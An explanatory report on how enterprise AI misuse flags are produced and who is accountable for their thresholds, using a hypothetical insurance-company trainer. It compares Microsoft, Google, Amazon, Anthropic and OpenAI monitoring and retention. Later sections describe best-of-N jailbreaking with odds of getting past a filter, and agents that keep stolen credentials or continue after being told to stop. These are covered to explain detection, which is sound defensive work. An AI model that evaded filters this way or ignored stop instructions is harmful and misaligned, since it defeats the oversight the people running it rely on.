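# Accountability for misuse-flagging thresholds that customers set in enterprise AI

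## Monitoring of AI use at work: the parties and the terms

Employers that give their staff an AI system often monitor how staff use it. Most of the monitoring is automatic. Software scores what people type and what the model answers, and passes some of it to a person who may read it. How much it passes on depends on a threshold, and many business products let the employer change at least some thresholds. The vendor is the company that supplies the model, the platform or the monitoring tool. The customer, or deploying organisation, is the employer or any other body that buys the system and gives its people access.

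In a hypothetical case, an insurance company builds an assistant for its staff on a model it rents through Microsoft's cloud, and connects the assistant to the compliance software it already uses for email and chat. A trainer pastes in a customer's complaint, which includes a passport number, and asks the assistant to turn it into a realistic threatening letter so that reception staff can practise dealing with one. The trainer means no harm, but the prompt contains a threat and a passport number, and up to three separate systems may examine it.

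### The path of one prompt

One of these is the vendor's abuse monitoring, which looks for breaches of the vendor's own usage policy. Microsoft describes how this works for the OpenAI models it hosts. A classifier (a model that sorts text by type of harm) grades the prompt and the answer. Other software then scores the customer's overall traffic on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether there are signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to bypass the model's safety rules. Microsoft doesn't give the score that triggers action, but a single threatening letter would probably count for little. By default, another AI model carries out the review, and authorised Microsoft employees step in when the automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the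 problem before losing access.

So the sanction falls on the insurance company, and Microsoft may not know who the trainer is. In a post about a separate feature that scores individual users, Microsoft notes that abuse monitoring works at the level of the customer's whole resource. To score individuals, Microsoft needs the customer to send an identifier with each request. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a similar identifier, which developers can make by hashing (scrambling) a staff member's email address. The identifier lets OpenAI respond to one suspect user, at first by slowing down the answers.

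Vendors differ considerably in who reads flagged prompts. Google Cloud may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised Google employees may assess them. On Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting models, the platform operator and the model's developer can be separate companies. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's cloud staff may read flagged traffic to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic does not receive it. A customer who rents the same model through Google Cloud must agree to share the data with Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a scheme in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* under which the flags go to the customer's own people.

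The guardrail is a filter that runs while the service processes the prompt, before any review by the vendor. Microsoft supplies the classifiers for guardrails in Foundry, its platform for building on AI models, and the customer chooses the severity at which they act. The customer needs Microsoft's approval to switch detection off altogether. According to Microsoft's configuration guide, only someone with the role of Foundry Account Owner or higher can create a guardrail, but a developer can name a different guardrail in the header of a single request, which overrides the standing choice. Either an administrator or the programmer who wrote the assistant could therefore have chosen the threshold applied to the trainer's letter. The service returns the result to the assistant's software as an annotation that gives a category, a severity level and whether the filter removed anything. Whether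 a human ever looks at it depends on what the company's developers built.

The last group is the tools the customer uses to monitor its own staff, most of which are older than the AI assistant. Communication Compliance, a Microsoft product that checks employees' messages against company policies, now covers prompts too. According to Microsoft's *Detect and manage risky interactions in AI apps*, a prompt that matches a policy appears in full in the reviewer's queue. The reviewer can tag it as compliant, noncompliant or questionable, warn the user, pass it to a colleague, mark it as misclassified or open a legal case file. Microsoft replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default, and suggests that the IT department might set the policies while a separate compliance team reads the messages.

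Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data leaving the organisation, typically including passport numbers. Insider-risk software combines many signals about one employee, such as file downloads or a resignation date, into a risk score. Microsoft offers customers an insider-risk template called "Risky AI usage", which scores prompts and responses and adds the result to the user's wider risk score. This score applies to the trainer individually, whereas abuse monitoring can lead to the insurance company losing its access.

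For a customer of Microsoft the division of labour looks roughly like this:

| Layer | Who runs the classifier | Who sets the threshold | Who reads the flag | Who can act, and on whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's abuse monitoring | Microsoft | Microsoft | An AI model by default, sometimes Microsoft employees | Microsoft, on the customer's access |
| Guardrail on the model | Microsoft | The customer, within limits | The customer's software, and people only if the customer arranges it | The filter, on the single prompt or answer |
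| Compliance, DLP and insider-risk tools | The customer, mostly with classifiers that Microsoft built | The customer | The customer's reviewers and administrators | The customer, on the employee |

### Scores, thresholds and errors

AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* defines a classifier as an algorithm that processes inputs and outputs and "assigns type of harm and level of confidence". For the trainer's letter, the type of harm might be violence.

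The score is the number or grade that comes with the type. Amazon's definition refers to the classifier's confidence in its label, while Microsoft's content filters grade severity, sorting hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm into four levels from safe to high. A classifier can be certain that a mild insult is an insult, but unsure whether an ambiguous sentence is a plan to hurt someone. Raising a confidence threshold would therefore exclude the ambiguous sentence, while raising a severity threshold would exclude the insult. An administrator who describes a threshold as "high" needs to specify which of the two the score measures.

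A threshold is the point at which the system acts. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a filter that scores text between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, the filter may miss harmful content, but what it flags is more likely to be harmful. Some thresholds are counts. According to Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts*, an alert generally appears only after a required number of messages have matched a policy, so one threatening message might wait in the queue without triggering an alert. Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* explains that customers can also adjust count thresholds in insider-risk tools, which changes the level and frequency of alerts.

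A flag is a record that a prompt, a response or a user crossed a threshold and may now go to review. One example is the trainer's prompt, stored in a compliance queue under the label "threat". A vendor's flag can be a log entry. OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs may hold prompts and responses together with the classifier's outputs, for up to 30 days by default. A flag can also give human reviewers access to a prompt. Microsoft lets its abuse reviewers read stored prompts only if the monitoring system has flagged them or they form part of a potentially abusive pattern.

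A false positive is a flag on something that was not misuse. Whether a prompt is misuse depends on the policy applied, and the vendor and the customer have different policies. Flagging the prompt with the trainer's letter as a threat is a false positive because nobody was threatening anybody, but flagging it for the passport number may be correct under the company's own data rules. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the policy behind it is stated.

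The remaining terms are easiest to define with an invented example. Suppose staff send 10,000 prompts in a month, 50 of which are misuse, and the system flags 40 of those 50 along with 199 of the 9,950 harmless prompts.

- Base rate: the share of all prompts that are real misuse. Here it is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%.
- Recall: the share of real misuse that the system flags. Here it is 40 in 50, or 80%.
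- False positive rate: the share of harmless prompts that the system flags. Here it is 199 in 9,950, or 2%.
- Precision: the share of flags that are real misuse. Here it is 40 in 239, or about 17%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that are flagged, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. In this example, the false positive rate is only 2%, yet 83% of the flags are wrong. An employee who has been flagged would want to know the precision.

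### Blocking and flagging

A system that blocks a prompt withholds the answer from the employee, while one that only flags the prompt gives the answer as usual and sends a record elsewhere. The same tool can often do either. Microsoft's guardrails for models offer the actions "annotate" and "annotate and block", and the employee could tell them apart only by whether the answer appears.

In DLP for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's ready-made office assistant, whether employees are told that a prompt was flagged depends on the policy. According to Microsoft, if the trainer had used Copilot under a policy that blocks passport numbers, she or he would have seen a message saying that the request contained sensitive information that the organisation does not allow Copilot to use. The default policy starts in simulation mode, which lets the prompt through, generates an alert and, if the customer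 has set this up, emails an administrator. Microsoft recommends adding the security team to those emails. Microsoft states on the same page that the default policy generates no tips for end users, although the name of its default setting includes the words "Show policy tips".

A block is not always obvious either. Microsoft warns that, during the preview of this DLP feature, the message in Word, Excel and PowerPoint might not make clear that a company policy caused the block. Another DLP setting only stops Copilot from searching the web when a prompt contains sensitive data. Copilot still answers from internal sources, so the employee might just get a slightly worse answer. Vendors can also steer a response. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company can automatically add instructions that change how its model Claude replies when a classifier detects a likely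 attempt to produce spam or malware.

Visibility affects which mistakes get reported. An employee who is wrongly blocked loses some work and has reason to complain, and the complaint reaches someone who can check the setting. A wrong flag leads to no such complaint unless someone tells the employee about it. In Communication Compliance, notifying the user is one of the reviewer's options. Staff may know that the company monitors prompts without knowing that a reviewer has read a particular one. Organisations therefore probably hear about their wrong blocks and undercount their wrong flags, though this is an inference from how the tools work, not a measured result.

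### Who answers for a wrong flag

Suppose a reviewer at the insurance company mistakes the letter for a real threat and passes it to the trainer's manager. Microsoft built the classifier, and an administrator at the company chose the threshold or kept Microsoft's default, but the error harms the trainer. If the system had missed a real threat, it would have harmed the person who received the letter, who also had no part in these decisions. In workplace monitoring of AI use, different parties normally build the classifier, set the threshold and suffer from the errors. This makes it hard to answer "who is accountable?", because "accountable" can mean at least three different things.

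Accountability can mean being able to state what the threshold is, who chose it and why. The administrator should be able to explain the threshold in this way, but not the score, which Microsoft's model produces. However, Microsoft's guardrails overview labels the "Low" setting as the least restrictive, though it flags everything from low severity upwards, and "High" as the most restrictive, though it flags only the most severe content. Judging by what each setting flags, these labels are reversed, and an administrator who trusted them could unknowingly misstate the company's policy.

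It can also mean correcting an error, and who can do so depends on the error. The customer can change the threshold, but only the vendor can retrain a built-in classifier. For persistent false positives in guardrails, Microsoft tells customers to contact its support staff. Reviewers in Communication Compliance can report some misclassified messages to Microsoft, but not yet those flagged by its Content Safety classifiers. The record about the trainer is separate, and only the company can correct it.

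The people who can correct a setting may also not be the ones who know it needs correcting. Microsoft has an administrator role that can edit DLP policies for Copilot but does not let its holder read the prompts to check whether the policies caught the right ones. In Communication Compliance, investigators and analysts read the messages and can view the policy settings but cannot change them. There are good privacy and security reasons for both restrictions, but a reviewer who keeps seeing harmless training material in the queue has to persuade a colleague to change the settings.

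Finally, accountability can mean liability, or bearing the legal or financial consequences. Contracts settle part of this between the companies. Amazon, for example, makes Bedrock customers responsible for what they and their end users put into the service. Such a clause covers harmful prompts but doesn't settle what anyone owes an employee called to a disciplinary meeting over a harmless one. The liable party also may not be the one able to explain or correct the error. An employer might be liable for a decision based on a score it cannot explain, while the vendor that could fix the classifier has no contract with the employee.

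## The settings a customer controls

An administrator who has to explain a flag needs to know which settings produced it. In some products the threshold is a severity level or a daily count of events, while in others the closest equivalent is a paragraph of instructions. Vendors also use the same words in opposite senses, so choosing "high" can produce the fewest flags in one product and the most in another.

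### Severity levels in Microsoft Foundry

A guardrail in Foundry is a named set of controls. According to Microsoft's overview, each control specifies a risk to look for, the point at which to look for it and the action to take. Customers can set a separate severity threshold for each of the four harm categories and, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, separate thresholds for prompts and answers. By default, Microsoft applies a medium threshold to all four categories for both prompts and answers, so the filter blocks anything the classifier grades medium or high.

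Microsoft's "low" grade for violence covers content such as violent scenes in fiction that don't glorify violence. "Medium" includes threats, bullying and intimidation, and "high" includes terrorist propaganda and plans for an attack. The trainer's letter could be graded low or medium, because it is both a threat and a piece of fiction. Under the default threshold, the trainer would get the letter if it were graded low and an error message if it were graded medium. A low threshold would block the letter at either grade, and a high one would let it through. Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others, so a company whose staff write in Polish would have to test what its medium threshold blocks.

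Microsoft gives the administrator who makes this choice conflicting guidance. In June 2026 its overview still had the labels reversed, with "Low" as the least restrictive setting, and Microsoft repeats them next to its severity definitions. In its guide to the older version of the portal, Microsoft correctly describes filtering from low upwards as the strictest configuration. In the overview's troubleshooting advice for guardrails that block legitimate content, Microsoft suggests that the level may be too restrictive, and adds "High blocking" in brackets. "Restrictive" there means blocking more content, so the newer labels can't be defended on the grounds that the high setting restricts flagging to the worst content.

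If staff complain that the assistant refuses ordinary requests, an administrator who followed the advice to lower the threshold might move it from medium to low, which would make the filter block more. A cautious administrator setting up a new assistant could make the opposite mistake. Microsoft's configuration guide recommends starting restrictive, which it explains as beginning with higher severity thresholds and adjusting downward later. An administrator who did this would start with the weakest filter and then tighten it while believing she was relaxing it. Further complaints would probably expose the move to low within days, but the start at high could last much longer because nobody complains about a harmful prompt that got through. A few test prompts would catch either mistake, and Microsoft recommends testing before production.

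An administrator may also look up a model's guardrail when it isn't the one in use. An agent, meaning an AI system that can use tools such as a search engine, can have its own guardrail, which fully replaces the model's. In an example from Microsoft, the model has a high threshold for violence and the agent has a low one. The agent's guardrail then scans prompts at the low threshold, and if it has no control for tool calls, tool calls aren't scanned for violence at all.

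Passport numbers fall under a separate filter for personal information. In the older portal, Microsoft lists it as a preview feature that is off by default and applies only to the model's answers. The trainer's prompt would therefore pass this filter unless the company had changed something.

In the older portal, customers need Microsoft's approval to annotate without blocking in the four harm categories, as they do to switch detection off. According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, the service can return a severity grade even for levels that the customer has chosen not to block. A developer could therefore use the assistant's own code to set a second threshold that does not appear in the guardrail settings, for example by copying every prompt graded low to a compliance mailbox.

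### Confidence and strength at Google and Amazon

Model Armor is Google Cloud's service for screening prompts and responses. *Create and manage templates* describes its filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, each with a confidence level that the customer sets. "Low and above" flags content at any level of confidence, "medium and above" leaves out the least certain cases, and "high" flags only the most certain ones. The words "and above" make it clear that a lower setting flags more content.

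Google Cloud explains elsewhere that these levels measure the filter's confidence that the content is offensive, so raising them may do little for the trainer. Because a realistic threatening letter is easy to recognise, the filter would probably flag it with high confidence at every setting. A severity scale leaves some room to distinguish a practice letter from an attack plan.

Model Armor also screens for prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to override a model's instructions or safety rules. Google Cloud recommends the high setting for this filter, to minimise false positives. In an earlier version of the same page, Google Cloud's example template used "low and above", the most sensitive setting available. The current template uses high, as does the command-line sample further down the page, but the Python sample sets "medium and above", and a sample in the programming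 language Go for updating a template still sets "low and above". A developer who copied the Python sample without considering the setting would get a more sensitive filter than Google recommends, and whoever wrote the sample would in effect have chosen the company's threshold.

The customer also picks a filter version, choosing between stability and newer detection models. When the version changes, the same confidence level may flag different prompts. Finally, the customer decides whether the template only inspects content or also blocks it.

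Amazon's equivalent is Bedrock Guardrails. Its classifier assigns each prompt and response a confidence level of none, low, medium or high in each of six categories. Customers set the filter's strength, and a stronger filter blocks content at lower confidence levels, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A low-strength filter blocks only content classified with high confidence, while a high-strength filter blocks content classified with low, medium or high confidence. Customers can set different strengths for prompts and responses. They can also choose to detect harmful content without acting on it, according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*.

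| Setting | Microsoft Foundry flags | Google Model Armor flags | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low severity and upwards | Low confidence and upwards | High confidence only |
| Medium | Medium severity and upwards | Medium confidence and upwards | Medium confidence and upwards |
| High | High severity only | High confidence only | Low confidence and upwards |

If the insurance company moved its assistant from Bedrock to Foundry and kept every filter on "high", the assistant would go from the strictest setting to the most lenient. A written rule that all the company's AI systems must run at "high" would therefore require the strictest setting on Bedrock and the most lenient on Foundry. To be usable, the rule would have to state what each product flags.

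### Policies written in words

A customer can also do without a level. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two models that label content according to a policy they are given. OpenAI released the models with open weights, so a customer can download and run them. That customer both writes the policy and operates the classifier.

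Suppose the insurance company's policy is "Flag any text that threatens a person with violence." The model would probably flag the trainer's letter. If the company adds "Do not flag material written for staff training", the model would probably let the letter pass, but it might also let through a real threat from someone who claims to be preparing a training exercise. Adding the sentence therefore has much the same effect as raising a threshold, with fewer false positives and more missed misuse. A log of threshold values would not record the change, because no number has changed.

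Written policies help with accountability because an employee can read one and argue with it, which is difficult to do with a setting like "violence: medium". But nobody can tell from the text alone how the model will apply the policy.

In an internal evaluation, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted a test item as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model got 46.3% of items right and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5-thinking, a much more general model, scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal classification tool, scored 52.2%. One wrong label makes the whole item incorrect, so the share of individual labels that were right may be higher than these figures. On ToxicChat, a public collection of user queries to a chatbot, the two safeguard models had F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 79.3%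 and 79.9%.

Neither test varies the wording of a policy to see how the labels change. An organisation that edits its policy would need to know this, and would have to find out by testing the old and new wording on the same prompts.

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate than a model reasoning from a written policy, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. With Safety Reasoner, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to pick out the content worth examining. A customer that copied this arrangement would probably have a numerical threshold again, this time for the classifiers that run first. OpenAI also warns that the reasoning its safeguard models show can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. An employee who asked why the model flagged a prompt couldn't fully rely on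 that reasoning as an explanation.

### Choosing which Copilot prompts to read

Communication Compliance is part of Microsoft's Purview suite of compliance tools. An administrator creating a custom policy chooses the users, the reviewers, the locations to watch, the conditions and the review percentage, according to Microsoft's *Create communication compliance policies*. The policy can apply to everyone, to selected users or to an adaptive scope, which is a group defined by attributes such as department. Conditions can include keywords, types of sensitive information and classifiers, some of which Microsoft says are built on large language models. The review percentage determines how much of the matching material goes to reviewers.

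An administrator in a hurry will use a template, and the templates differ in ways the administrator may not expect. According to Microsoft, the template for Copilot sends 100% of matches to review but has only two kinds of conditions: Prompt Shields, which detect attempts to bypass a model's rules, and classifiers for protected material such as song lyrics. Neither would match the trainer's prompt. The template for inappropriate text includes a threat classifier, but it covers email, Teams and the workplace network Viva Engage, not AI apps. For the letter to reach a reviewer as a threat, somebody at the insurance company must have added AI apps to that policy or written a custom one.

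The template for sensitive information applies to the passport number. It also leaves out AI apps, and its review percentage is 10%. If the administrator added AI apps but didn't change the percentage, about nine in ten matching prompts would never reach a reviewer. So two trainers could paste in the same complaint, and only one might have to explain it.

At the other extreme, an administrator can have every prompt reviewed. Microsoft suggests that organisations new to AI monitoring might want to do this to "get a feel for" how staff use the applications. It tells them to include all AI apps, set the review percentage to 100% and leave the conditions empty. An older version of this advice covered only Copilot, but the current one also covers AI apps that staff visit in a browser. In a training module, Microsoft also suggests starting with a broad policy like this and refining it later.

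This policy matches every prompt and every answer, so a flag is not evidence of misuse. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts with 50 cases of misuse, recall would rise to 100% and precision would fall to 0.5%. The queue would still look the same as one produced by a classifier, and a reviewer who didn't know that the conditions were empty might assume that each item had been flagged for a reason. Microsoft's warning about the policy says that a large organisation could reach its storage limit and have to narrow it, but doesn't address employees' privacy.

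### Counting events in Insider Risk Management

Insider Risk Management scores people over time, and most of its thresholds are counts. It scores a person only after the customer has included them in a policy and a triggering event has occurred. In Microsoft's example, an employee covered by a policy on data theft by departing staff gets no risk score until the HR system reports a termination date. Other policies can start scoring after a serious data loss alert or, more controversially, after signs of workplace stress.

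Microsoft's *Use Generative AI app activities as policy triggers* (2025) announced an option to use AI activity itself as a trigger for policies on risky AI usage, with general release planned for late September 2025. The option has no effect until an administrator configures it. After that, a risky prompt can bring an employee into a policy's scope, and similar prompts can then raise the employee's score.

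Indicators determine what adds to the score. All of them are off by default, so the customer must select at least one. The generative AI indicators cover Microsoft's Copilots, other connected AI applications and AI sites that staff use in their browsers. In its indicators for risky AI usage, Microsoft also counts responses from AI tools that contain sensitive information. An employee's score could therefore rise because Copilot's response included a salary figure that the employee hadn't asked for.

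Insider Risk Management can use DLP alerts as an indicator, but only those from email and two file-storage services. It does not use DLP alerts from Copilot, which Microsoft says is by design. A serious DLP alert can therefore add to the trainer's score if the trainer emails the passport number, but not if the trainer pastes it into Copilot. A generative AI indicator might still pick up the Copilot prompt.

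Score boosters raise the score for reasons other than the activity itself. The customer can boost the scores of people whose activity is above their own usual level for the day, people in a priority group, and people with an earlier case that ended in a finding of a policy violation. Another booster applies to "potential high impact" users, whom the software identifies by their seniority, the number of people who report to them, their administrative permissions and how much sensitive content they handle. A claims manager and a new recruit could therefore get different scores for identical prompts, which may be sensible, since a leak by the manager could do more damage.

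Microsoft shows how event counts turn into alerts with an example from SharePoint, its file-sharing service. The administrator sets three daily levels for each SharePoint indicator, at 10, 20 and 30 events. If an employee has had a triggering event, one to nine events in a day have a minimal effect on the score and tend not to produce an alert. From 10 events, alerts tend to be low severity, from 20 medium and from 30 high. An employee who has had no triggering event could reach 45 events without getting a score.

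The alert volume slider then controls which of these alerts appear. Microsoft's *Configure intelligent detections in insider risk management* describes three positions, and the selected one applies to all of the customer's policies. The table applies each position to the example.

| Events in a day, after a trigger | Usual severity of the alert | Slider at "Fewer alerts" | Slider at "More alerts" |
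|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Usually no alert | None | Usually none |
| 10–19 | Low | None shown | Most shown |
| 20–29 | Medium | Some shown | All shown |
| 30 or more | High | All shown | All shown |

In the default position, reviewers see all the high-severity alerts and what Microsoft calls a balanced amount of the others. An employee with 12 events would probably go unnoticed at "Fewer alerts" and be flagged to a reviewer at "More alerts". If the administrator halved the levels to 5, 10 and 15, the same 12 events would tend to produce a medium alert. Microsoft warns that "Fewer alerts" could miss true positives and that moving towards "More alerts" might bring more false positives, but it gives no figure for either.

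The example says "tend to" because boosters and other indicators can also change the score. The example is about files, but if a company applied the same numbers to risky prompts, someone who writes practice threats for a living would reach ten much sooner than a colleague who did it once. Customers can instead compare some activities with the user's own usual level. This helps people whose use is consistently heavy, but someone who rarely uses AI and then spends a day writing all the threatening letters for a training course would stand out.

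### Recommendations from ten days of activity

Few administrators will know whether a threshold should be 10 or 40, so Microsoft's software can suggest one. If the customer turns on analytics, the software examines the previous ten days of user activity and recommends thresholds for the built-in indicators. Administrators who prefer to choose their own thresholds also start from these values.

The administrator also sees a gauge with the approximate number of covered users who exceeded the lowest threshold for at least one selected indicator. A list below it shows the five indicators with the most such users, which Microsoft suggests adjusting first to reduce "noise". The administrator can open a graph for each indicator that shows how many users exceeded each possible value. In Microsoft's illustration, the threshold for sharing SharePoint files with outsiders is 38, and selecting the bar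 at 50 shows that about 22 users shared at least 50 files on at least one of the ten days. The administrator can select other values until the number of users looks manageable.

Microsoft describes the graph as counting users who reached the value on at least one day, but it describes the summary beside each indicator as counting users who exceeded the value on average over the ten days. Someone who shared 60 files on one day and none on the other nine would count towards the 22, but the summary would leave them out because their average is only six a day.

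These figures describe how much people did. The graph would look the same whether all 22 users were stealing data or sending contracts to clients. Someone would have to investigate at least a sample of the cases to find out which. The software also uses the ten days as the baseline for its recommendations. If that period included a busy quarter-end, or several people were already misusing the system, the software would probably suggest higher thresholds.

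In *Insider Risk Management*, its roadmap entry for the feature, Microsoft promises an "optimal number of alerts", and it presents its tuning advice as a way to avoid having too many or too few. This is a reasonable aim for planning a team's work, since alerts are useless if nobody has time to read them. But the number of alerts doesn't measure accuracy, so an administrator who justifies a threshold by saying that the software recommended it has justified it only in terms of workload. Microsoft advises customers with too few alerts to enable more indicators, cover more users, lower the thresholds or move the slider, but doesn't suggest checking whether there was little to find.

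The customer may not get even this much for the text of messages and prompts. Microsoft notes that the live analytics aren't available for indicators from Communication Compliance, which can cover Copilot prompts. The analytics also give no recommendations for indicators the customer has built, and the graph disappears if the policy covers only specific users.

### Prompts read through the vendor's own interface

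Customers can buy the monitoring tool from a company other than the AI supplier. Nightfall's *Configure Policies for Claude Enterprise* explains how to connect Nightfall's data loss prevention software to Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's assistant for businesses, through the Compliance API, which passes content to outside compliance tools. The administrator picks detection rules from the company's existing library, which may cover personal data, health records, payment cards, source code, or passwords and other secrets. The administrator also decides who receives alerts and can limit the policy to certain users or projects.

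None of these steps involves setting a threshold. Any threshold would be in the detection rules, which the company may have written years earlier for email. A rule that worked well on email could perform quite differently on prompts, where people paste whole documents and ask for a summary.

The policy can't block anything, because Nightfall checks content only after Claude has passed it on. To block content, a customer needs separate Nightfall software on the employee's computer. The administrator can choose whether to notify the employee. If the trainer pasted the passport number into Claude, Claude would answer as usual, and the security team could get a message that the trainer never sees.

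### When the number stays the same

The insurance company can change who gets flagged without adjusting a severity level or a daily count, sometimes by leaving a field empty. An empty scope in Nightfall's policy for Claude covers every user and project, and empty conditions in Communication Compliance cover every prompt.

The software may also encourage the customer to widen a policy's scope. When a Communication Compliance policy covers only selected users, the administrator can turn on a feature that checks everyone else's messages for matches. It reports these people only in aggregate, and nobody can read their messages until the administrator adds them to the policy. But Microsoft recommends adding them, and repeats the recommendation until the administrator acts on it or turns off the feature. A policy that began with the claims department could gradually spread to the whole company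 this way, without any change to the classifier or threshold.

The software can also assign reviewers by default. According to Microsoft, if a customer switches on the Communication Compliance indicators in Insider Risk Management, the software creates a new policy and makes everyone with the Insider Risk Investigators role a reviewer of it. An administrator must still give them another role before they can open the messages. A different link between the two products detects threatening, harassing or discriminatory messages and includes every employee by default. Anyone who sends five or more such messages within 24 hours comes into scope for the insider-risk policy. Customers can change the users and classifiers afterwards, but only if someone knows that the policy exists. The choice of reviewers also affects how a flag is handled, because a security investigator may be looking for data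 theft where someone from the training department would recognise a training exercise.

The longer the company keeps the material, the further back a flag can reach. Microsoft doesn't store prompts or answers for content filtering, so there may be nothing to review after the guardrail blocks a prompt unless the company keeps its own log. Communication Compliance keeps messages, and investigators can still see existing alerts and messages after an administrator pauses a policy. In Insider Risk Management, an administrator can add an employee by hand, which brings up the previous 90 days of that person's activity even though no alert existed at the time. The booster for earlier violations reaches back further if the company keeps the case. If a reviewer wrongly recorded the trainer's letter as a violation last year, the trainer's next risky prompt would start with a higher score than a colleague's.

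## Detection by the vendor, review by the customer

Some misuse is visible only when someone compares new prompts with old ones. Suppose that over three weeks somebody in the insurance company's IT department asks the assistant how the claims database checks passwords. They then ask for a script that lists open ports on the office network, a summary of a known flaw in the company's file-transfer software, and help with uploading a large folder to outside storage. Each request could be routine, but together they could be preparation for stealing the database or for moving it to a new supplier.

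### Why a score for each prompt isn't enough

A classifier that scores each request separately will probably give all four low scores, and rightly, since each is harmless by itself. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because a threshold low enough to catch these four requests would also flag much of the IT department's routine work. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* includes a similar example, in which requests that each look like ordinary research may turn out to be an attempted cyberattack when read together.

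Repeated attempts can also defeat a filter that is usually right. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different versions of the same prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Suppose a filter has a 1% chance of wrongly passing each version, independently of the others. An attacker who sends 300 versions then has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Software that detected the pattern and suspended the account after 50 attempts would cut that chance to about 40%.

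Another reason stolen logins are hard to spot is that a thief may send prompts that would be unremarkable from a colleague and are odd only for the account's owner. AI agents make detection harder because they can work across many sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. OpenAI also wants to catch agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop, which nobody can detect without seeing the earlier instruction.

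To detect any of this, somebody has to keep the earlier prompts. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the vendor doesn't keep prompts and responses after processing them. It may still keep the scores, as Anthropic does with the results of its safety classifiers, even for customers with an ordinary ZDR agreement. Those might be enough to notice 297 blocked attempts from one account. They wouldn't reveal much about the four IT requests, because their low scores would look like any other four low scores.

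### The dispute over retention in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. The rule affected organisations with a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, which had to turn on retention for any workspace that used the new models but could keep ZDR in the others. An insurance company, for example, could use Fable 5 for marketing and keep ZDR for legal work by using an older model there. Most business customers were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their prompts for a time.

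Anthropic combined the rule with limits on its own staff, who by default could not read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could get access in certain cases, such as when an automated system had flagged something. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

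Many customers in regulated industries still found the models difficult to use on these terms. According to Anthropic, some work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and those rules don't allow access for even an approved reviewer at Anthropic. Customers must also notify their own customers and update contracts when they add a vendor that holds their data. Anthropic published this account together with its solution, so it naturally emphasized the objections that the solution meets. But Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, also attributes the policy change to pushback from enterprises.

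On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system designed to look for patterns across interactions without letting OpenAI's staff see the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the scheme mentioned earlier that sends flags to the customer's own people.

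In June, Anthropic argued that detecting these threats required temporary retention. But EFS wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. It apparently accepted weaker detection for these customers for several weeks, which suggests that retention was less strictly necessary than the June rule implied, at least for large and well-known firms.

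EFS entered public beta in late November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*; Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). It works with Claude bought directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. The 30-day requirement still applies to customers outside the scheme and now also covers the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI had planned to start its rollout in September. Its current developer documentation lists Private Safety Processing among the available arrangements and refers to a setup guide and a technical white paper.

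### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Under EFS, the insurance company's prompts and Claude's answers go into storage that the company rents from its own cloud provider, such as Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls this material "Sealed Safety Data". The "zero" in zero data retention therefore refers only to what Anthropic keeps.

The customer can encrypt the data with its own keys, and it sets the access policies and audit logging. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the customer's traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. The software has to read the content to do this, so the customer must presumably let it decrypt the data, though the keys still protect the prompts from people at Anthropic.

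When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case. Security staff can fetch the case from the company's storage or through an API and add it to the system where they collect other security alerts. According to Pogorelec, a Safety Case doesn't include prompts or responses. A reviewer who wants to know what the IT employee typed has to look for it in the company's own records.

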